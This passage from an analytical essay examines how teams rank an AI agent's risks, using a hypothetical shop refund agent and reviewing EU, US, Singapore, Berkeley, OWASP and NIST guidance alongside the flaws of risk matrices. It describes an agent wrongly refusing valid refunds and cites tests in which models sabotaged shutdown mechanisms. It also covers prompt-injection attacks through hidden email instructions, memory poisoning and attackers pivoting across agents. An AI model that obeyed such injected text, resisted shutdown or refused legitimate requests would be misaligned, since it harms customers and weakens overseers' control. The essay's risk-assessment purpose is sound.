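Like the Act, the CEN-CENELEC draft defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Clause 6.3 covers estimating risks, and clause 7 covers evaluating them. In ordinary product-safety practice, estimation assigns a probability and a severity to each risk, and evaluation compares the result with a limit. Together the two clauses fill about three of the draft's 71 pages, which leaves little room for detailed scales that would work for every kind of AI system. According to the introduction, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular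 system.

Clause 4.4 of the draft covers risk acceptability criteria, the limits set in advance that determine whether a risk may be accepted. According to its scope, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Providers can set different limits even when each limit is objective. The shop's agent discloses another customer's data once in 10,000 tasks. One provider might accept one disclosure in 5,000 tasks and another only one in 100,000. Both limits are objective because anyone with the same count can check them, but the agent passes the first and fails the second. Assessors within each company would all agree, but a regulator comparing the two companies would find opposite decisions about the same risk.

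The draft restricts this freedom somewhat. Providers must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when they judge whether a system is suitable for the market, and an annex covers objective evidence for setting the criteria. Competitors' failure rates may show what is achievable for an established product, but there may be no such figures for a new kind of agent.

CEN-CENELEC also requires separate criteria for the overall residual risk. A system could pass every individual limit and still cause too much harm in total. To check this, the provider has to decide how to add the harm from a disclosure of private data to the harm from an unfair refusal. Ranking B against D requires the same value judgement.

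### Fundamental rights and averages

Annex C of the draft has one part on how the protection of fundamental rights varies and another on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with those rights. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

Rights are hard to fit into a scale of probability and severity because an average may not show who bears the harm. The shop's agent wrongly refuses 50 valid refunds in 10,000 tasks, a rate of 0.5%. Suppose customers who write in a second language account for 1,000 of those tasks and 30 of the wrongful refusals. Their rate is 3%, compared with about 0.2% for everyone else. The overall rate would still be 0.5% if the refusals were spread evenly, so a team that scored only this rate would give both cases the same likelihood.

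Comparing costs does not reveal the problem either, since each refusal costs 40 euros in both cases. A team could record the unequal treatment as a separate scenario, score it as a more severe form of D, or set a limit on the gap between groups. Each choice is defensible, but D's rank can depend on which one the team makes, so assessors would need to make the same choice for their rankings to match.

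### What has happened to the draft

National standards bodies consulted on prEN 18228 during the summer, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives 30 July 2026 as the closing date. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that Germany's standards body then opened another comment period, from 11 September to 11 November, on a German and English edition. In October, the European Parliament's timeline listed one harmonised standard for high-risk AI as published and the rest as still under development. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18228, about eight months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply.

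In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to speed up the AI Act standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that if a draft passes the enquiry and skips the usual formal vote, the committee will address the comments in the next version. If national bodies asked for common scales or acceptable levels, providers might have to wait for the second edition.

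The Parliament listed only one standard as published: EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a regulation database, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over the system's life cycle, which helps providers demonstrate compliance with Article 17 of the Act.

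Article 17 requires a quality management system that includes the risk management process from Article 9. EN 18286 can therefore help, much as ISO/IEC 42001 certification does, by making someone responsible for the process and its records, but it does not supply the missing scales or limits.

### US guidance for banks

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, its guidance on model risk management. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model results. The guidance mainly covers harm to the bank, such as financial loss, poor decisions and a damaged reputation. A bank that used the shop's agent would therefore count A and C in full, while an Article 9 assessment would mostly leave them out.

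SR 11-7 says banks should keep an inventory of their models, validate them and monitor them in use, and validate the more important ones more rigorously. Model risk rises with complexity, uncertainty about inputs and assumptions, breadth of use and potential impact. Like NIST's advice on which systems to examine first, these factors are for comparing whole models, not the scenarios within one. The guidance provides no common scale or formula for combining them.

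Two of its other practices would help with reproducibility and validity. One is "effective challenge", a critical review by objective, informed people with enough influence to get changes made. The other is outcomes analysis, in which the bank compares a model's results with actual outcomes. At the shop, a reviewer could question why the team expects 5 false refunds a month, then check the logs to see whether there were 5 or 20. This check would work poorly for C, which is too rare to appear reliably in the logs.

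Agents fit SR 11-7 awkwardly because they take actions, such as issuing a refund or deleting a record, as well as producing estimates. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) report in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* that SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, a 2026 letter on model risk, explicitly exclude generative and agentic AI. Only SR 26-2 could exclude today's language-model agents explicitly, because SR 11-7 predates them by more than a decade. On that reading, a bank that gives an agent access to customers' accounts cannot take a ranking method from either letter. It could still borrow effective challenge, preferably by having the reviewer rank the scenarios before seeing the first team's list.

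## What guidance written for AI agents adds

In 2026 several public bodies published guidance specifically on AI agents. The guidance makes an agent's risks easier to find than the general standards do, because it lists the properties that make an agent dangerous and the ways agents fail. It also gives assessors a better starting point for the unit and the scales, and some tiers and limits that could serve as a decision rule. It helps less with ranking, because assessors still have to write most of the scales and the rule for combining them, and it offers almost no evidence on whether assessors agree.

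### Singapore's factors

IMDA published version 1.5 of Singapore's framework in May 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. The framework lists five factors that affect impact and five that affect likelihood. Access to external systems is on both lists, so there are nine distinct factors.

| Factor | Affects | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use case | Impact | Handles payments, which tolerate few errors |
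| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads customer records and keeps memory across sessions |
| Access to external systems | Both | Reads email from strangers and replies to it |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can change records as well as read them |
| Reversibility | Impact | Can pay a refund it wrongly refused, but cannot recall an email |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Issues refunds without an employee's approval |
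| Task complexity | Likelihood | Has to apply a refund policy to individual complaints |
| Outside provider or operator | Likelihood | Comes from a provider, so the shop sees little of its workings |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Works alone, unless the shop connects it to other agents |

Version 1.5 added the last two rows. A team using only ISO 31000 might never ask about either, or about the agent's memory, which IMDA says increases the risk from sensitive data.

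IMDA gives no scales, weights or cut-offs for these factors. It illustrates each factor with two contrasting examples, such as an agent that summarises internal meetings and one that makes payments. An assessor can see which of the two is riskier, but not by how much, or where to rank an agent that falls between them.

Without shared weights, two teams can give the same ratings and still rank the scenarios differently. Suppose both rate scenarios B (disclosing a customer's data) and C (deleting records in bulk) from 1 to 3 on three of the impact factors. One team adds up the ratings, while the other counts scope twice because it worries most about agents that can change things.

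| Scenario | Sensitive data | Scope of actions | Hard to reverse | Plain sum | Scope counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The first team ranks B higher and the second ranks C higher. Nothing in IMDA's text gives a reason to prefer either ranking. Scoring systems such as OWASP's and TrustX do assign numbers to properties like these.

Adding up the likelihood factors is also a problem because they overlap. IMDA notes that a system can become complex through a combination of other factors, such as complex tasks and greater autonomy. A team that scored system complexity, task complexity and autonomy would count some of the same risk twice. IMDA also calls its list non-exhaustive, so another team could add its own factors.

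IMDA wrote the list to help organisations decide whether an agent suits a use case, once they have weighed the risks against the benefits, so most of the factors describe the whole agent. The shop is ranking four scenarios that involve the same agent. Its provider is the same in all four, so that factor doesn't help rank them. Reversibility and scope are useful for the ranking because they vary from action to action.

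To find individual scenarios, IMDA recommends threat modelling, which works out step by step how an attacker could compromise the system. It also suggests taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through the agent's workflows. If the shop traced an incoming email this way, the trail would lead to the refund tool and reveal A. The shop would probably still miss D, the wrongly refused refund, because it can happen without an attacker or untrusted data.

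IMDA says some risk will always remain after safeguards, and it also leaves each organisation to set its own rule for deciding whether that residual risk is tolerable.

### Tiers, levels and limits

Some companies in IMDA's case studies have written their own decision rules. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the types into three tiers.

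- Tier 1 contains 60% of requests, such as password resets. The agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
- Tier 2 contains 30%, such as corrections to links between systems. The agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve any action.
- Tier 3 contains 10%, such as security changes. The agent does not touch them.

This goes further than anything in the general standards because every tier leads to a definite action. If the shop copied it, deleting records in bulk would almost certainly be in tier 3, and the agent would lose that permission.

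The case study does not include the scoring scale or the cut-offs between tiers, so another company could not reproduce the sorting. Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 and permission modifications in tier 3, but granting someone access usually means modifying their permissions, so people could disagree about which tier applies. IMDA does not report whether a second team sorted the requests the same way.

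None of the three questions covers likelihood, and this omission could distort the shop's ranking. A wrongly refused refund costs little and the shop can pay it later, so D would probably fall in tier 1. A false refund costs more and is hard to recover, so A might fall in tier 2. Yet D costs more than A each month because it happens ten times as often. The reviewer might notice this in the two-weekly checks, but only by looking at refusals as well as payments.

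The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, their data and the human oversight they receive. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's system architects. MSD can use the levels to decide which agents to scrutinize most, but not which of an agent's risks to treat first.

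The Berkeley profile also recommends defining levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026). The profile, in full the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, extends NIST's AI framework to agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues published it in February 2026 at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

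That makes six levels, compared with MSD's five and IMDA's four degrees of human involvement. "Level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless the assessor names the scheme.

The profile also recommends human checkpoints. An organisation might require a review after the agent has worked unsupervised for a set time, after it has made a set number of calls to other software, or when it makes a request outside its defined scope. Such triggers are easy to reproduce, since anyone can count calls, but they only determine when a person steps in and don't show which risk is largest.

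A Stanford Law School critique objects that an agent may already have made the important decisions by the time it reaches a threshold. The critique promotes its own catalogue of 48 controls as the remedy, but the objection applies to C, because a checkpoint after 100 calls will not prevent the records from being deleted if one call is enough to delete them.

According to the same critique, the profile recommends emergency shutdown but also cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. Two assessors could therefore judge the residual risk differently. One might assume that a shutdown would stop a deletion halfway, while the other might not count it as reducing the risk at all.

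*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) sets the simplest limit, advising organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The centre wrote this guidance with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps this advice.

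The agencies do not define "low-risk" in the recommendation. A strict assessor would say that the shop should not use its agent at all, because the agent reads personal data and pays out money. A more lenient assessor would approve the agent because a typical refund is small. The guidance also recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. To apply that advice consistently, the shop would have to decide which refunds count as high-stakes.

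### Common names for what can go wrong

Lists of agent risks give two teams shared names, which helps them check that they are ranking the same things.

The best-known guidance written for AI agents is probably the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) dates the list to December 2025. Its ten categories include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, poisoning its memory and failures that cascade from one step to the next. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling, along with MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

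The shop cannot use the top-ten list as a ranking. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute it to a large community of practitioners, with expert review, which is a good reason to check for all ten categories. But the list does not give an assessor a formula for placing a new risk, or for moving an old one when the circumstances differ. For example, the hidden instructions in scenario A are a case of goal hijacking, and A has the lowest expected monthly cost of the shop's four scenarios.

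The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use five broader categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the shop, an organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up customers' accounts, then adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses it to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, and gains access to data and money.

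The agencies classify this example under design and configuration, but excessive privileges and the links between agents also contribute to it. It also combines the harms of A and B, so the categories alone are not enough to determine what counts as one risk.

In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool and inherits the broad privileges of the purchasing agent that uses it. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments. A team that rated each tool separately would rank that tool near the bottom. For similar reasons, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for assessments that follow an agent's whole trajectory, and it finds the same emphasis in the Berkeley profile.

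NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative develops standards but does not provide a method for ranking risks. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a more specific document, a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft is part of NIST's "Super Intelligence" series, so named because US agencies now use that term for AI in general. Comments are open until 18 December.

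The draft indexes attacks on agents, so readers can cite a specific entry. If two teams cited the same entry for the hidden email instructions, they could be fairly sure they meant the same attack. The attacker's capabilities could also help estimate likelihood, since far more people can email the shop than can tamper with its database. But the index covers only attacks, so it has no entry for an agent that refuses valid refunds through its own error.

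### How many frameworks cover agents at all

To measure how well existing frameworks cover different AI risks, Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, compared eight of the company's risk categories with 18 frameworks, including laws, standards, guidelines and academic lists. They recorded a close match if at least one risk in the category corresponded closely or exactly to something in the framework. The table shows the counts for four of the categories.

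| Eticas category | Close match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

The paper describes the pattern for agents as the starkest, although environmental impact has fewer close matches. Agents stand out because of where their matches are. ISO/IEC 42001 has none, while the EU AI Act and NIST's AI framework have only weaker ones. Three of the five close matches are with texts written for agents: OWASP's list, a profile from the Cloud Security Alliance and a certification scheme called AIUC-1. The other two are with IBM's AI Risk Atlas and AIR 2024, a list of risks drawn from regulations and company policies. The paper's discussion names only four frameworks with direct coverage, omitting AIR 2024, which its table counts as a close match.

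Eticas's auditors made these comparisons by hand, against the company's own categories, and the authors call the results tentative. The 18 frameworks do not include Singapore's or Berkeley's, so the counts understate the guidance now available on agents. The counts also make that guidance look more useful to an assessor than it is, because a framework only has to name a risk to count as a close match. OWASP's list, for example, is a close match but gives the shop no way to rank A against B.

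### Scores for severity

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) comes closer to recommending a scale. NIST wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One of its voluntary practices is to establish "clear indicators, criteria, and severity scoring" for control incidents and near-misses. But NIST lists incident severity scores as an area for future work, so organisations that follow the practice have to devise their own for now.

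The definition of a control incident also affects which risks get a score. An agent causes one when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. NIST treats actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, so the false refunds in A would not normally qualify, although an unprompted bulk deletion would. If the shop scored only control incidents, it would leave A off the list, however many refunds the attackers obtained.

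Counting near-misses could help with a scenario as rare as C. If the agent tried to delete records in bulk and a permission check stopped it, the shop would have a relevant event to score before it lost any data.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish a severity scale, but only for the leaking of personal information. Their worked example uses published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The testers placed email addresses in the text given to the model and measured how often it revealed them. The model revealed them in 0% of trials when it was given no example of a leak to imitate, 51% after one example and 84% after three.

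The Eticas scale converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5. The combining rule then takes the highest severity, which gives the model an E, the worst grade. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide how easily the model's protection collapsed.

The thresholds depend on how the leak happens. The highest severity starts at a leak rate of 60% for information that a user has entered, but at 30% for personal data that the model memorised in training, because the people concerned may not know that the model holds it. An assessor who disagrees with that value judgement can still see it and apply it.

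Two assessors using the scale could still disagree about scenario B, in which the shop's agent discloses another customer's data in 0.01% of its tasks. That rate comes from ordinary tasks, not hostile tests, but an assessor who went by it alone would probably choose the lowest severity. Under the same guidance, a single proven leak in a regulated setting may justify a higher severity whatever the rate, and a second assessor could rely on that to grade B much more harshly.

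The authors ran their method from test results to final grade, but they report no trial in which two auditors graded the same system separately. They also keep the thresholds for the other risks private, as part of the service Eticas sells. An outside assessor can therefore check the grade for leaked personal information, but could not repeat an Eticas assessment that also covered risks A, C and D.

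## Writing comparable scenarios and scoring them on a grid

No standard, law or guide gives the shop a complete method, so it has to put one together. It first needs to choose the unit it will rank, then the scales and a rule for combining them. A common choice is the likelihood-impact grid, which is quick to use but can put risks in the wrong order even when every assessor scores them correctly.

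### Writing a scenario

Two teams are more likely to score the same thing if each scenario states a cause, the agent's action, the harm, who suffers it and a time period. The table shows scenario A in this form.

| Part | Scenario A | What two teams might do differently without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An email contains hidden instructions | One also counts refunds that the agent gets wrong unprompted |
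| Action | The agent pays a false refund | One also counts attempts that a permission check stopped |
| Harm | The payment costs 150 euros | One adds the cost of investigating it |
| Who is harmed | The shop | One adds the delay to honest customers |
| Time period | A month of 10,000 tasks | One writes 5 (a month), the other 60 (a year) |

The description should also list the safeguards that the score assumes.

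*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) provides a template for describing agent risks. The template is part of the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. A risk is described by a part of the system, a way of failing and a hazard. There are three ways of failing: the agent itself fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. Written this way, C could be a data security risk caused by agent failure in managing files and data.

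The template prompts a team to ask whether an accident or an attacker caused the deletion, which matters because the safeguards differ. Yet the framework's example of a deleted database lists both causes in one entry. The template also leaves out who is harmed and over what period, so the shop would have to add both.

### Splitting and merging scenarios

The ranking depends on how broadly a team draws each scenario, even if everyone uses exact figures. B costs the shop an expected 3,000 euros a month, second to C's 4,000. Suppose a team splits B into three scenarios by cause: the agent confuses two customers with the same name, carries details over from an earlier session, or attaches the wrong file. If each happens once every three months, each costs an expected 1,000 euros a month. D, at 2,000 euros, now ranks above all three, although the agent behaves as before.

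Merging can have the opposite effect. If another team combines A, B and D into "the agent mishandles a customer's case", the new entry costs 5,750 euros a month and replaces C in first place.

Published analyses differ widely in how finely they divide a process. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, found that earlier analyses of radiosurgery listed from 86 to 409 possible failures. Some of the difference may come from equipment and scope. Teams also chose to work on different shares of the failures they listed, from the top 5% to all of them. A 5% rule would cover about 4 failures on the shortest list and 20 on the longest.

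The shop could tell its assessors to split a scenario only where the parts need different safeguards or harm different people, and to also record the combined total. In B, checking customer numbers would help with the confused names, while clearing the agent's memory would help with the old details, so the two parts deserve separate entries. The 3,000-euro total would still show the shop's total loss from disclosures.

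### Scoring the four scenarios

Many grids label their levels of likelihood and impact with words. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) reports a survey of people in occupational safety about which words work best. The shop uses numbers instead. Each cell below contains the product of its two levels, and the letters show where the scenarios fall.

| Times a month | 1: under 100 euros | 2: 100 to under 1,000 | 3: 1,000 to under 10,000 | 4: 10,000 to under 100,000 | 5: 100,000 or more |
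|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: 100 or more | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: 10 to under 100 | 4 **(D)** | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 1 to under 10 | 3 | 6 **(A)** | 9 **(B)** | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 0.1 to under 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: under 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 **(C)** |

The products rank the scenarios B, A, C, D. Expected monthly losses rank them C, B, D, A.

| Scenario | Product of levels | Expected loss a month |
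|---|---|---|
| B: discloses a customer's data | 9 | 3,000 euros |
| A: pays a false refund | 6 | 750 euros |
| C: deletes records in bulk | 5 | 4,000 euros |
| D: refuses a valid refund | 4 | 2,000 euros |

The four scenarios form six pairs, and the grid ranks three of them in the wrong order, as many as tossing a coin for each pair would on average. This happens because each level is one higher than the last, while the frequency or cost it represents is about ten times higher.

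- **B above C.** A deletion costs about 133 times as much as a disclosure, but C's impact level is only 1.7 times B's. Disclosures are 100 times as frequent, and B's likelihood level is three times C's. In euros, C's higher cost outweighs B's higher frequency, but in levels it doesn't.
- **A above C.** False refunds are 500 times as frequent as deletions, which triples the likelihood level. A deletion costs about 2,700 times as much as a false refund, but its impact level is only two and a half times as high.
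- **A above D.** Wrongful refusals are ten times as frequent as false refunds, which raises the likelihood level by only a third. A false refund costs less than four times as much as a wrongful refusal, but that is enough to double the impact level from 1 to 2.

Adding the levels would suit this grid better than multiplying them, because each level represents a power of ten, and multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. With addition, B and C tie on 6, and A and D tie on 5. The scores no longer show the difference between 4,000 and 3,000 euros, but they don't put a smaller loss above a larger one. Other scenarios could still come out in the wrong order, because in the middle of the grid a sum of 5 can represent up to almost 10,000 euros a month and a sum of 6 as little as 1,000.

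The direction of the numbering also matters. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises a review by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel of 30 oil-industry papers that used grids. Five of the papers gave the worst level the lowest number, while the rest gave it the highest. If the shop numbered its levels from 1 for the worst to 5 for the mildest, the lowest product would mark the greatest risk, and the ranking would be C 5, B 9, D 10 and A 12. This matches the order by expected loss only by coincidence. If a deletion cost 100,000 euros instead of 400,000, C would keep its score and stay at the top, although its expected loss would fall to 1,000 euros a month.

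A scenario's score can depend on how broadly the scenario is defined. The merged entry for A, B and D covers 56 events a month at an average of about 103 euros, so it scores 8. B alone scores 9, although the merged entry includes all of B's losses. If a team counts a month's wrongful refusals as one event costing 2,000 euros, D's score rises from 4 to 9, the same as B's.

A grid cannot correct for this afterwards. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes an ISO standard's warning that users cannot add up risks on a grid, for instance by treating a given number of low risks as equal to a medium one.

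Small errors can matter too if a scenario is on the boundary between two levels. B happens exactly once a month, the minimum for level 3. If a team counted only nine of the ten disclosures in ten months, B would drop to level 2 and its score would fall from 9 to 6.

### What Cox proved about grids

Other grids can also rank risks in the wrong order, as the shop's did. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. One reason is that very different risks can share a cell. B's cell, for example, covers expected losses from 1,000 to almost 100,000 euros a month.

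Grids can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. On a grid from a US military standard, both would arguably be "frequent", but the ounce would count as negligible harm, so the ten-pound spill would get the higher rating. But over a week, the ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the other.

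According to Cox, grids can be "worse than useless" if frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Vatanpour and colleagues explain his example of a grid with two levels on each axis. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the boundary between low and high is 0.5, and the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both axes, so the grid rates it low. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on one axis, so the grid rates it medium. But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.14 for the first risk and 0.065 for the second, so the risk rated low is more than twice as large as the one rated medium. The shop is exposed to this problem because its most frequent scenarios also cost it the least.

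Cox then worked out what a coloured grid would need in order to be at least roughly right. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his three conditions:

- Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green one.
- Betweenness means that a small rise in both likelihood and impact cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
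- Consistent colouring means that risks of similar size get the same colour, at least at the two extremes.

These conditions rule out most grid designs. Suppose a red cell covers likelihoods and impacts above 0.5, and the green cell below it covers the same impacts but likelihoods under 0.5. A green risk with a likelihood of 0.49 and an impact of 1 has a product of 0.49, while a red risk with 0.51 for both has a product of only 0.26. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, so a grid needs at least one other colour between them.

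Cells in the bottom row and the left column always include risks close to zero, so they cannot be red either. With three colours, the conditions allow only one pattern for a three-by-three grid and one for a four-by-four. Krisper gives two patterns for a five-by-five grid.

Those patterns assume evenly spaced levels. On an evenly spaced grid, C and D would both have to be green, C because it is in the bottom row and D because it is in the left column, even though together they account for most of the shop's expected loss. The shop's tenfold levels avoid this restriction, but each cell still covers a wide range of losses.

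### Tests of grids and the case for keeping them

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of -0.81 between severity and frequency. On a grid whose levels increased tenfold at each step, the larger observed risks fell in the higher category, but risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

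The team could produce a wrong order only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. The grid then rated two generated points, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, as medium and a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 as low. The real data were therefore an easier test for the grid than Cox's theory is, especially as they contained no high risks. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that grids should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

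Other defenders argue that a grid's main purpose is to get people talking and to separate obviously serious risks from trivial ones. A rough tool may be enough for that, provided the team doesn't discard a scenario because of its score alone. If the shop discarded every scenario that scored below 6, it would drop C and D, which account for about 62% of its expected losses.

JPT reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that grids improve decisions about risk. Few researchers had run experiments, so this doesn't prove grids are useless. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues later ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants, described in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021). In one, they showed people flood risks either in a short text or on one of three grids, then asked them to compare the risks. Across both experiments, grids were not always better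 than text.

Numbering the levels to reflect their real spacing helped. Sutherland and colleagues give the example of labelling levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 when each is five times as likely as the one below. The shop's equivalent would be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With these labels, assessors could keep multiplying. B and C would tie on 10,000, and A and D on 1,000, the same ties they would get by adding the ordinary levels.

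*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes another way to improve grids. Its framework derives warning levels from probability forecasts, so that forecasters can later check how well the warnings performed. The shop could do something similar for A, B and D, but C is too rare to check quickly.

Critics offer two alternatives. Wolters Kluwer would spend the time on accident scenarios and critical safeguards instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. Krisper recommends replacing grids with estimates in real units that include their uncertainty. If the shop trusts its figures, it can multiply them to get expected losses in euros, which avoids the errors that come from the levels. The result still depends on the estimates, though, and the one for C may be little more than a guess. If deletions happened once in 1,000 months instead of once in 100, C's expected loss would fall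 to 400 euros and C would move from first place to last.

### The risk priority number

Engineers and hospitals often use failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways a process can fail and rates each failure's severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect. The team usually scores each of these from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

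Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why this number misleads. The ratings are ordinal, meaning they show only order, so their product has no clear meaning. Drawing on work by Bowles, they add that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and that 24 different combinations of ratings produce the number 120.

Suppose two failures both rate 8 for detection. One rates 3 for severity and 8 for likelihood, and the other rates 8 for severity and 3 for likelihood. Multiplying the three ratings gives both a score of 192, although the first might resemble a wrongly refused refund and the second a deleted database. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first score but only 24 to the second, because the effect of changing one rating depends on the other two.

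The detection rating brings a further problem for agents, because early detection does little good when nobody can undo the action.

Shebl and colleagues also compared two hospital teams' analyses of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of types the teams had not listed, including 7 missed doses. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The sample is small, and staff probably don't report every incident, so the reports are an imperfect standard. But the missed doses show that careful scoring cannot make up for an incomplete list.

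The car industry replaced the risk priority number in 2019, when two trade bodies, AIAG in the United States and VDA in Germany, published a joint handbook with action priority tables. Teams still rate severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10, but they look up each combination in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority for action. The tables put most weight on severity, then on likelihood and then on detection, whereas the old formula treated all three alike. Two teams with the same ratings get the same priority. The tables do not rank failures within a priority, and their validity depends on the judgements used to create them.

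Other fields still use the number. *A reliability analysis method for Christmas tree in operating conditions*, a study of the valve assemblies on oil wells, describes it as the commonly used method. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, which covers drugs in clinical trials, also uses it. Team members separately rated each failure from 1 to 5 and used the median. They treated failures as high-risk if they had a severity of 5 or were among those with the highest overall scores. If the shop added the severity rule to its grid, C would get attention despite its low product.

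### A grid made for AI agents

GovTech Singapore's ARC framework applies a grid to agents. It begins with a register of 46 risks, which helps teams start from the same list. Some risks come from an agent's components, such as its memory, and others from the system's design or from what the agent can do. The project's website, *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from risks specific to a particular capability.

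The shop would look up business transactions for A and data management for C. The register also covers leaks between memory sessions, one possible cause of B. D is harder to place, but could come under insufficient reliability of the language model. A matches two entries, hidden instructions in data and unauthorised transactions, so the shop would still need a rule against counting it twice.

Khoo and colleagues recommend rating impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, but they don't define the levels in numbers. In an example about an agent that builds web apps, they give the deletion of database tables or files a likelihood of 4 because other coding agents have done it, yet they also call such failures "relatively rare". An assessor who thinks of likelihood as frequency could reasonably choose 2.

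Each organisation then sets a minimum for impact and another for likelihood. Risks that reach both minimums count as relevant and need safeguards. The main example is Researcher, an imaginary agent that searches the web and writes reports, with minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues count hidden instructions on malicious websites as a relevant risk for Researcher. They score its impact 4, because the effects could spread beyond the system, and its likelihood 5, because attackers have succeeded in real cases without any access to the system.

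The example is hard to reproduce in full. The main text lists ten relevant risks by number, while the detailed ratings mark nine, and only three appear in both. Two of the numbers in the text do not exist in the register, which may have been renumbered without updating the example. The detailed ratings also list the inability to audit failures twice, with an impact of 1 in one row and 2 in the other.

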